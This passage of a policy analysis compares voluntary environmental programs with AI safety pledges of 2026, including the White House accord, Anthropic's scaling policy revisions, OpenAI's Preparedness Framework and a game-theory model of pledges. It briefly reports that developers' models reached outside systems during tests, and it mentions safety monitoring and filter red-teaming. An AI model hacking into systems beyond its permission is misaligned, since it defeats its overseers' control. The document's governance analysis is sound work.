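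The last three rows fit the idea that strict rules keep firms out, but Energy Star doesn't. A manufacturer needs more than a promise to get the label for a product, yet Energy Star has by far the most participants. The label helps sell refrigerators, and many more firms are eligible, so the number of participants depends on much more than how strict the rules are.

The 33/50 program is a better test of how far leniency alone can raise participation. It demanded very little, yet 83% of the companies the EPA invited didn't join. Most of them probably saw too little benefit in membership or never gave the invitation much thought. Coglianese and Nash similarly conclude that no government program has persuaded a large fraction of polluting firms to join.

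Some state programs have easy and hard tiers run by the same agency, so the two can be compared. Virginia's easiest tier had about four times as many members as its hardest, so the hardest would have matched its total effect only if each member improved about four times as much. In Wisconsin, each member of the top tier would have had to improve nearly 14 times as much. Nobody has measured whether members of the hardest tiers improved by that much more.

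Large polluters were more likely to join 33/50, and Vidovic and Khanna (2011) found that, within member companies, plants with larger emissions were more likely to take part. This wasn't harmful adverse selection, because the EPA wanted the biggest polluters to join and never certified them as clean. Performance Track, by contrast, presented its members as top performers, so a dirty member undermined the whole program.

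Governments want every frontier developer to sign AI pledges, especially the developers that worry them. Signing also lets a company present itself as responsible, so a pledge that admits everyone can bring a reckless developer under some supervision but gives it the same credit as a careful one.

### Three pledges in the autumn of 2026

Frontier developers had three new texts to consider between September and December 2026. Their responses can show whether companies chose among the texts based on how much each required.

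#### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House accord on September 29, in what CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* describes as a time of growing calls for tighter guardrails. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to four layers of control:

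- The company monitors what its models can do and how well they are aligned, both in training and in use. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical risks and makes sure that models don't hack into systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

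The clause on hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems during tests. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to the text, turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

These commitments deal mostly with who checks the controls. Each company decides how good its own controls must be, so developers with weak safeguards could comply as well as those with strong ones. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more favorable. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation, but one that leaves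 other questions unanswered.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of one signatory, Meta, reportedly drafted the text. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner for China's president the week before. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign*, adds that he was talking to Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sent a draft around before the White House lunch where the companies signed. Huang helped gather support. Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the chief architect, though two of them said Huang and administration officials had also shaped the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

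Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to." An accord meant for the whole industry has to be acceptable to the least willing company, much as the six firms in the example would vote for a standard below the most productive one. Even so, Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, both attended the lunch.

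Both companies clearly had the chance to sign the accord, so their absence is more informative than most. The accord's demands are unlikely to have stopped them, since both had already signed the EU Code in full, which is stricter and is backed by law.

#### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

The Paris Call followed on November 9, when President Macron gathered about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers in person and by video. The signatories promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, and Macron emphasized independent public evaluation and better sharing of alerts when serious incidents occur in his announcement. But the text sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak, as Stanciuc reports. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States didn't sign.

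The Dumfries House Principles are the least specific of the three. They came out of a meeting that King Charles hosted in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation drafted them over about two months. Developers agree to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. Other principles cover fairness, human dignity and the environment. LaCasse notes that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. The king said the process included "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", so even general principles required some negotiation.

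| Company | White House accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google, Nvidia | Signed | No | Signed |
| Microsoft | No | Signed | Signed |
| Meta, xAI | Signed | No | Not named |
| Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Synthesia | No | Signed | Not named |
| Sakana AI | No | On one of two published lists | Not named |
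| Amazon | No | No | Not named |

The last column relies on press reports that give five companies as examples, so others may have signed too.

Google signed the accord but not the Paris Call, and Microsoft did the reverse. No single ranking of the two texts by difficulty can explain both choices, because if difficulty decided who signed, a company that accepted the harder text would also accept the easier one. A company might find one particular clause hard to accept, but none of the clauses looks hard for companies that had signed the EU Code.

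The sponsor seems to matter more than how strict the requirements are. Anthropic and OpenAI signed everything, but no other company signed both the American and French texts. Most of the companies that signed only the Paris Call are European or Canadian and may never have received a White House invitation. Google's and Microsoft's choices are harder to explain, though relations with a particular government may have influenced either.

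Among developers, Meta's choices fit the stringency explanation best. It signed the text its chief executive had drafted, stayed out of the Paris Call, and had earlier refused the EU Code because the Code went too far. But all three autumn pledges are lenient, so we can't tell from them how many developers would have signed a strict one.

### Is it better to start lenient and tighten later?

The White House has begun to add detail to its accord. On December 3, it published dates that the six signatories had agreed with its AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards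 for those controls, and it will "aim" to convene the board committee.

The dates make the accord easier to check but not much more demanding. Anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has hired an auditor, but the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Some of the companies may also be doing much of what they pledged anyway. Anthropic, for example, already had METR's evaluators inside the company.

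Still, the accord gained deadlines within ten weeks, which supporters of a lenient start can point to. Their case depends on companies finding it harder to leave a program than never to join. In the example of the six firms, suppose the sponsor first requires one unit of effort, so that all six join, and then raises the requirement to three. The fifth firm would now lose 3 by staying and the sixth would lose 6. If a firm would lose 6 in reputation by leaving publicly, both will stay. The program ends up with 18 units of effort, compared with 12 if it had required three units from the start.

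Other factors can help a lenient program become stricter. A company that has already hired safety staff and built testing tools may find further safety work easier, and a sponsor can learn which rules work before making them strict. Andrew King observes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that programs often need new rules as they grow, and that the more effective ones give members a forum for negotiating them.

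The chemical industry tightened its programs slowly. The manufacturers launched Responsible Care in 1989 with no deadline for carrying it out. They introduced optional reviews in 1994, and in 1996 they told members to have every practice in place by the end of 1999. In 2000 the board decided to rank the 191 members on parts of the code and show the ranking to all of them, but the reviews were still optional. The distributors took seven years to move from self-assessment to compulsory on-site audits.

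The delay before requirements tighten can cancel the advantage of a lenient start. If the six-firm program stays at one unit for five years before moving to three, its total effort won't catch up with the strict program's until the tenth year, even if no firm leaves. If it tightens after one year, it catches up by the end of the second. A chemical plant may run for decades, so slow improvement can still be worthwhile there. But a frontier developer may release several generations of models before a slow program conducts its first audit.

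Another reason to start strict is that a lenient program admits members that would lose from stricter rules and gives them a say in whether to tighten. In the example, they would agree to raise the requirement from one unit to two, but not to three. Firms can also anticipate the tightening. The sixth firm only breaks even under the one-unit rule, so it will refuse to join if it expects the requirement to rise to three. To get it to join, the sponsor would have to hide its plan or give the firm something in the meantime.

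A weak agreement can do harm before it is strengthened. Coglianese and Nash describe the worry that voluntary programs make a problem seem to be under control, which takes pressure off politicians to make hard decisions. A lenient agreement that delays a law by two years and never gets stricter has made things worse. Even if a program does tighten its requirements, careful firms may no longer want to join because bad early members have damaged its reputation.

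Starting with strict requirements also has a serious weakness in AI, because careful firms can't make up for one that stays out. Lenient commitments at least establish who is responsible for safety inside each company and give outsiders someone to question.

On this evidence, a lenient start works best when someone other than the members can quickly force the program to tighten its requirements. In the chemical industry, the distributors' suppliers did this. The White House could do it for the accord, and a government has tools that a trade association lacks. Lenox suggests, for instance, that governments could favor members when awarding contracts, provided the program actually screens out bad performers.

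The administration has set deadlines, but LaCasse reports that the consequences for a company that misses one, if any, are so far unknown. If a signatory has no auditor on January 1 and nothing happens to it, the others will have little reason to take the January 31 deadline seriously.

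## Why do firms stay, and why do they leave or weaken their promises?

A company that no longer wants to keep a pledge can resign openly, stop doing what it promised without telling anyone, or remain a member and rewrite the promise to fit what it now wants to do. If it quietly lapses, the sponsor may expel it.

A company can most easily rewrite a commitment that it set for itself. A bank that wants an alliance to loosen its rules has to persuade other members to vote for the change. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company. Rivals, customers and regulators have no vote. The company also stays on every list of signatories, since the Seoul commitments allow such revisions.

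### Banks leave a climate alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks and the backing of the United Nations Environment Programme. Members promised to cut the emissions from their lending and investment to net zero by 2050. Membership grew to more than 140 banks before the largest ones left.

| Date | Banks that left |
|---|---|
| December 6, 2024 | Goldman Sachs |
| December 20, 2024 | Wells Fargo |
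| December 31, 2024 | Citigroup, Bank of America |
| January 2, 2025 | Morgan Stanley |
| January 7, 2025 | JPMorgan Chase |
| Later in January 2025 | Canada's largest banks |
| March 2025 | Several of Japan's largest banks |
| July 11, 2025 | HSBC |
| August 1, 2025 | Barclays |
| August 7, 2025 | UBS |

In October 2022, 19 state attorneys general, all Republicans, demanded documents from the six largest American banks about their membership in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Texas, which bars companies it judges to be boycotting fossil fuels from much of its public business, was also reviewing members. The six banks stayed despite years of pressure, then left within five weeks of one another, between Donald Trump's election and his inauguration. They probably expected the federal government to join the states in pressuring them.

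In April 2025 the remaining members voted to drop the requirement that banks align their targets with limiting warming to 1.5°C. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left anyway, which suggests that strict rules weren't the reason. Barclays said it left because most of the global banks had gone and the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work. The alliance shut down on October 3, 2025, after another vote, though more than 100 banks had never resigned.

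Departures cluster because a firm that leaves with others draws less criticism than one that leaves alone. Suppose staying costs a bank $5 million a year in legal risk and lost business. Leaving alone would cost it $8 million in bad publicity, but leaving with five others would cost it only $2 million. Each bank would then stay until it expected five others to leave with it, so membership can look stable for years and collapse in weeks.

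### Expulsion for missing a deadline

The Science Based Targets initiative, a nonprofit that checks companies' climate targets, gives companies two years to submit a target after committing to set one. In March 2024 it marked 239 companies' commitments as removed because the companies had missed the deadline. Microsoft and Unilever were among them, losing their net zero commitments but keeping their approved shorter-term targets. Without the deadline, few people would have noticed these lapses.

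The UN Global Compact asks companies to follow ten principles on human rights, labor, the environment and corruption, and expels those that repeatedly fail to publish an annual progress report. By early 2011 it had expelled more than 2,000. Jette Steen Knudsen studied the expulsions that year and found that small firms were more likely to be expelled than large, publicly traded ones. Small firms may have no one assigned to write the report, and few outsiders who would notice if they were removed.

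Neither sponsor judged these companies' conduct when it removed them. The Compact doesn't verify the reports, so it can keep a firm that treats its workers badly but files on time, and remove a better employer that forgets to file. But a rule about paperwork takes little work to enforce, and it is clear whether a company has broken it.

Despite these exits, research in 2026 found that the number of net zero targets among large listed companies had held roughly steady. A bank could leave the alliance and keep its own target, as most of those that left said they would, but it was then free to revise that target on its own. Wells Fargo dropped its goal of net zero financed emissions in February 2025, about two months after it resigned. A steady number of targets is also weak evidence of how demanding they are, and keeping a promise for 2050 on a website requires little of a company in 2026.

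### What holds members in place

The banks stayed while leaving would have attracted attention and while their largest competitors were also members. They left when the threat from politicians who opposed the alliance grew and the benefits of membership shrank. Government threats can push firms to join voluntary programs, and the banks' departure shows that they can also push members to leave.

Past spending can also lead a company to keep a commitment, because continuing is often cheap once the safeguards are in place. For example, in May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 ("AI Safety Level 3") protections, which include filters that block dangerous questions about biological and chemical weapons, and stronger security for model weights. When it rewrote its policy nine months later, it kept its promise to maintain these protections. The promises it removed were for more expensive safeguards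 that it hadn't yet built.

No developer appears to have publicly resigned from the White House or Seoul commitments. Resigning would attract press coverage, and the commitments require so little that a company would gain almost nothing by leaving. Weakening is more likely to appear in the changes developers make to their own safety frameworks.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. In the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures couldn't keep up.

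Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025), if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the company would first try temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those weren't good enough, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until its security met the standard.

That version had an escape clause in a footnote. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, since its models would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

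Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced the general promise to pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the governance institute GovAI call it the policy's most significant update yet. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to doing the latter alone. The current version, 3.4, keeps that structure.

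| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards aren't ready | Use equivalent temporary measures, or withdraw the model; pause training until security is adequate | No general duty to pause, though Anthropic "would strongly consider" it |
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model | Same rule | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as the lead lasts |
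| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case | Same rule | Delay until Anthropic's own protection is at least as good |
| A rival goes ahead without strong safeguards | May lower the requirements, after a public acknowledgment | No promise to delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI research done by AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress. A model that helps a well-funded team design a new biological weapon, but doesn't automate research, wouldn't trigger any of the promises to delay. In version 2.2, Anthropic anticipated a higher set of safeguards, ASL-4, for the nearest equivalent of that threat, but had not yet defined them. In version 3.4, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more kinds of misuse.

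In exchange, Anthropic took on new duties to publish. Every three to six months it issues a Risk Report, in which it describes the dangers of its models and argues that the benefits justify them. It also keeps a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and grades its own progress. Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it has met at least one of them early: in October 2026, almost three months before the target date, it finished building an internal system for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters.

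#### The company's reasons

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the change. Its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time it ended. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade rivals or governments that they should act too.

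Government action had also been slow, and one company might not be able to build some of the safeguards for future models alone. Anthropic cites a RAND Corporation report which concluded that protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition".

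Anthropic's central argument is that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic adds that it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Openly rewriting the policy is at least easier for others to criticize than weakening it through its definitions.

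#### The critics' answers

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no lab's safety promises are worth anything. Others asked why any company should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep.

Anthropic can answer that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy and had warned of this case in the footnote. But the footnote applied only if a rival reached a danger threshold without adequate safeguards. In the current policy, the company acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen" and says it wants to prepare for it. It therefore gave up the promise before the event that would have excused breaking it. That weakens the claim that competition forced the change, although waiting might have meant rewriting the policy in a crisis,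 with a dangerous model already on the market.

Anthropic had loosened the policy before, in smaller revisions. It finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that reached the previous one. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with access to the weights. Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good, but a sponsor with outside members would have had more trouble getting this series of changes through.

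The revisions have both strengthened and weakened the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. In July it committed to disclosing every redaction, but it also stopped sharing fully unredacted reports with all regular staff and now promises them to at least 200 employees. Version 3.4, the policy's eighth revision and the fifth of 2026, was still current on December 2, according to Anthropic (2026).

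A company can also still pause after it has stopped promising to. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would hold back its next frontier model for six weeks to improve its protections against unauthorized hacking. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) adds that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay if progress by January isn't good enough. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community. Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's share price is weak evidence that investors reward caution, but it counts against the idea that they always punish it. Outsiders can infer less about future pauses from this delay than from a kept promise, because they can't know what would lead the company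 to pause again.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI reserved a similar right in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements," the company wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). To do so, it would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

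Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. Another objection is that the framework was too vague for the clause to matter much. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the framework's clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company, but argues that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The revision also removed persuasion, such as political manipulation, from the dangers the framework covers and left it to OpenAI's other policies.

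OpenAI's condition on overall risk is less protective than it looks. Once one unguarded model is on the market, a second may add little danger, so OpenAI could meet the condition most easily when the risk was already highest. Five more companies could each correctly decide that their own model added little danger, and the public would then face six unguarded models instead of one.

So far OpenAI has tightened its practice more often than it has used the clause. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest level of danger in its framework. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in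 reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has changed less than its practice. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how it complies with the laws in California and the EU, in which it called the framework still "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August it promised to revise the framework. But it still linked to the April 2025 version on September 1, when it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level, and it appears not to have published a replacement by early December.

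### A model of races, pledges and punishment

Both companies wrote their clauses assuming that a promise can't survive if rivals ignore it. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues used evolutionary game theory to work out when safety pledges survive.

In their model, two companies race to finish a valuable AI system. In each round, a company works either safely, at a cost of 1 and a speed of 1, or unsafely, at no cost and a speed of 1.5. Each round, the companies divide a small market benefit of 4 in proportion to their speeds. The first to complete 100 steps wins a prize of 10,000, which they split if they tie. But a company that works unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

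Suppose the chance of disaster is 60%. Two safe companies share the prize, so each receives 50 a round from it, plus 2 from the market and minus 1 for safety, for a total of 51. An unsafe company racing a safe one takes the whole prize in two-thirds of the time. Including its market share, the unsafe company earns about 152 a round, but it has only a 40% chance of avoiding disaster and keeping those winnings, so it averages about 61.

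| Average payoff per round | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Company works safely | 51 | 0.6 |
| Company works unsafely | 61 | 31 |

A company does better by working unsafely whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if both worked safely. With these numbers, companies tend to settle on unsafe work against their common interest when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, the risk of disaster is enough to make them work safely.

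Han and colleagues then let companies sign a pledge to work safely, for a small fee. The pledge takes effect only if both companies sign. This produces five strategies.

| Strategy | Signs? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safe developer | No | Always works safely |
| Open racer | No | Always works unsafely |
| Cheater | Yes | Works unsafely anyway |
| Lenient signer | Yes | Works safely if the rival signs, unsafely if not |
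| Punishing signer | Yes | Does the same, and punishes a rival that signs and cheats |

The simulated population has 100 companies. They meet in pairs, tend to copy strategies that have earned more, and occasionally try a random one. The researchers calculated the share of time the population spends on each strategy.

In this model, punishing signers dominate when the risk of disaster is in the lower part of the range where interests conflict. The pledge holds because it is conditional. Signers stop working safely if their rival refuses to sign, so an open racer can't exploit them. The racer earns 31, while two signers each earn 51 minus the fee.

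Cheaters are the remaining danger, since they sign to earn the 61. Punishment reduces a cheater's speed by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5. A punisher that slows itself by only 0.3 continues at 0.7 and still finishes first, but if it slows itself by a full 1, it stops and the cheater wins. Consistent with this arithmetic, Han and colleagues found that cheaters persist when punishment is inefficient. When an outside institution punishes cheaters instead, so that no signer has to slow itself down to punish, the results are similar, though weaker if the penalty is halved.

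The model counts only the harm a disaster does to the company that caused it and leaves out the harm to everyone else, which matters most in AI safety. As a result, unsafe racing comes out as the better outcome for everyone when the chance of disaster is below about 33%. That can't be right for a system that might help someone kill thousands of people. The model also assumes that a signer can see when its rival cheats. Nuclear operators have a system for inspecting one another, but AI developers have no comparable way to check a rival's training run, or to slow the rival down if they find a broken promise. Governments can slow a developer down, as the brief US export controls on Anthropic's models showed in June 2026.

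### Are conditional promises more durable, or only weaker?

A promise that depends on what rivals do requires less than an unconditional one. Whether it leads to fewer pauses in practice depends on whether the company would have kept the unconditional promise. Suppose that in the coming years Anthropic faces ten situations in which a model is ready before its safeguards. An unconditional promise would require a pause in all ten, while a conditional one would require it only in the three where rivals are careful or far behind. If competition would have led Anthropic to break or rewrite the unconditional promise in the other seven, the conditional promise leads to just as many pauses and is more honest. If embarrassment would have made Anthropic pause in two of those seven, the conditional promise leads to two fewer pauses.

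The argument for conditional promises is that they protect careful companies from being exploited. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that help developers cooperate on safety. One is that a developer loses little by cooperating when others don't, and a conditional promise limits that loss. Another is high trust between developers, which a conditional promise can damage if each company decides privately when its rivals have failed to reciprocate.

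The signers who punish others in Han and colleagues' model know whether a rival has signed. Anthropic's conditions are much harder to observe. Its duty to match competitors applies only if it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for safety, and it concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell. When there is doubt, its promise to delay doesn't apply. OpenAI's requirements, by contrast, stay in force until it confirms that a rival has changed the risks. OpenAI's clause is stronger in that respect, though OpenAI also judges the evidence itself.

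Anthropic's version has advantages too. Both companies' clauses let them do less when a rival is careless, but Anthropic's also requires it to do more when its rivals are careful. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that others are just as dangerous, its chief executive can't approve the Risk Report without the board and the Trust. The report must also publicly explain how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with competitors'.

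If two companies each promise to pause only when the other does, both can also keep their word while they continue to race. Treaties avoid this by setting a date or threshold for taking effect. The Montreal Protocol was to take effect once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, had ratified it. No country had to act alone, and none could claim afterward that it was still waiting for the others. An AI pledge could work the same way if it bound all its signatories once a certain group of developers had joined, with an outside evaluator to confirm compliance. Anthropic and OpenAI instead wrote their conditions separately, and each decides for itself whether the other has met them.

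## What predicts signing without changing anything?

A company that wants credit for a pledge without the burden of keeping it can stay signed up, leave the wording alone and carry on as before. Researchers call this symbolic participation, which means joining a program without changing the conduct it is meant to change.

A firm may sign without changing anything because it ignores the rules or because it already met them all. Most studies test whether members improve more than similar non-members, and both kinds of firm would fail that test. To tell them apart, a researcher also has to know how well each firm was doing when it joined.

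### Responsible Care without outside audits

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, grew out of the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, where gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% by 1990. Polls also showed that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. A careful company therefore couldn't protect its reputation alone, and in 1989 the industry's trade association made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

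The program's codes contained more than 100 management practices but no emissions target. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company decide how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. An association board member described its enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox tested whether members changed, using federal records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally release, and scored each plant on how far it was above or below that amount.

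Members were generally dirtier than non-members, so they had plenty of room to improve, but they improved more slowly from 1990 to 1996. A member's score improved by 0.045 points a year less than a comparable non-member's, on a scale where firms typically differed from the average by about 0.8 points. Over six years the gap would add up to 0.27 points, about a third of that typical difference.

A stricter model compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, which removes the effect of any permanent differences between firms. In this model, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, but few firms joined or left in those years, so there was little data for the comparison. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that the program slowed members' progress, and more confident that it didn't speed it up.

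The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only 2 among members, possibly because Responsible Care drew public attention to the companies that had stayed out. If so, the program caused part of the non-members' progress, and comparing the two groups makes it look less effective than it was.

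#### Did joining make pollution worse?

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticized this study for not dealing fully with selection bias. Companies that find it hard to cut pollution might join to learn from others, and they would improve slowly in any program. The two researchers therefore looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. Suppose local regulators put pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey. The company has to clean up that plant anyway, so joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper, and its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey shouldn't affect pollution in Louisiana except through the program, so it can be used as an instrumental variable.

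Their final version, published in 2013, covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, compared with similar plants whose owners hadn't joined. Pollution relative to a plant's size rose by 15.1%. The average plant in the sample was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so an effect this large would cancel almost four years of reductions.

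The method fails if companies copy improvements from one plant to another. A company that develops a cleaner process in New Jersey may well install it in Louisiana, whether or not it belongs to a program. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In an earlier draft covering 2,735 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found an increase of 7% to 9% in air pollution relative to plant size, but only in some versions of the model. Neither the draft nor the later paper found that members cut pollution more on average, which agrees with King and Lenox.

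Joining might increase pollution if it led regulators to scrutinize members less. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that Responsible Care members had fewer planned inspections than other chemical companies, and possibly more lenient ones. The overall chance of an inspection didn't fall, because regulators also inspect plants in response to problems. But planned inspections were more stringent, so members received significantly less attention.

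The program may have done better on safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), a companion study of the same period, found that joining made accidents at a plant less likely. An explosion can kill a company's workers and destroy its equipment, so the company has its own reasons to prevent one, while its legal emissions mostly harm the neighbors. Members may have used the safety advice and ignored the rest. A program can therefore be symbolic on one goal and effective on another, and a single verdict on the whole program would hide the difference.

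### What compulsory audits changed

The association announced in 2002 that it would require outside certification. It launched the system in 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. Accredited auditing firms visit a company's headquarters and a sample of its plants, and the company has to renew its certificate every three years, according to an early draft of one evaluation, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013).

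The change created a natural test of whether audits work. If they do, members' emissions should have fallen faster after 2005 relative to those of chemical plants outside the program. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) made this comparison for 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used 1,136 plants over the same years and also found no significant effect on accidents.

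These results suggest that an auditor is not enough to make a pledge work, but the auditors were only checking management systems. A company had to show that it set environmental goals, assigned people to them and reviewed its progress, and it could pass even if its emissions were high. Laws also covered 75% of the program's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, so even a strict auditor would mostly have been checking things that companies already had to do.

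The timing may also hide some benefit. Members knew from 2002 that audits were coming, and any early improvement would count in the "before" period. The data end only three years after the deadline for the first certificates.

### Late joiners and firms that join because it is free

Responsible Care shows that a program can fail to change how its members behave. Other studies compare members of the same program to find out which are likely to keep their commitments.

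Climate Challenge was an agreement between the US Department of Energy and the electric utilities to limit greenhouse gas emissions by 2000. The industry was openly trying to avoid a law. Each utility chose its own target and could miss it or leave the agreement without penalty.

*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) studied 132 large utilities. Sixty-two signed up to a voluntary environmental program at an official ceremony in March 1995, after helping to negotiate its rules. Another 21 joined later and 49 never did. The utilities that signed at the ceremony cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity significantly more than non-members, but late joiners and members as a whole did not.

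The early joiners had been under more pressure. They were more likely to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws, to spend heavily on dealings with regulators, and to be among the biggest sellers in their state. They had also invested more in air pollution controls before the program started. Late joiners had invested less than the utilities that never joined.

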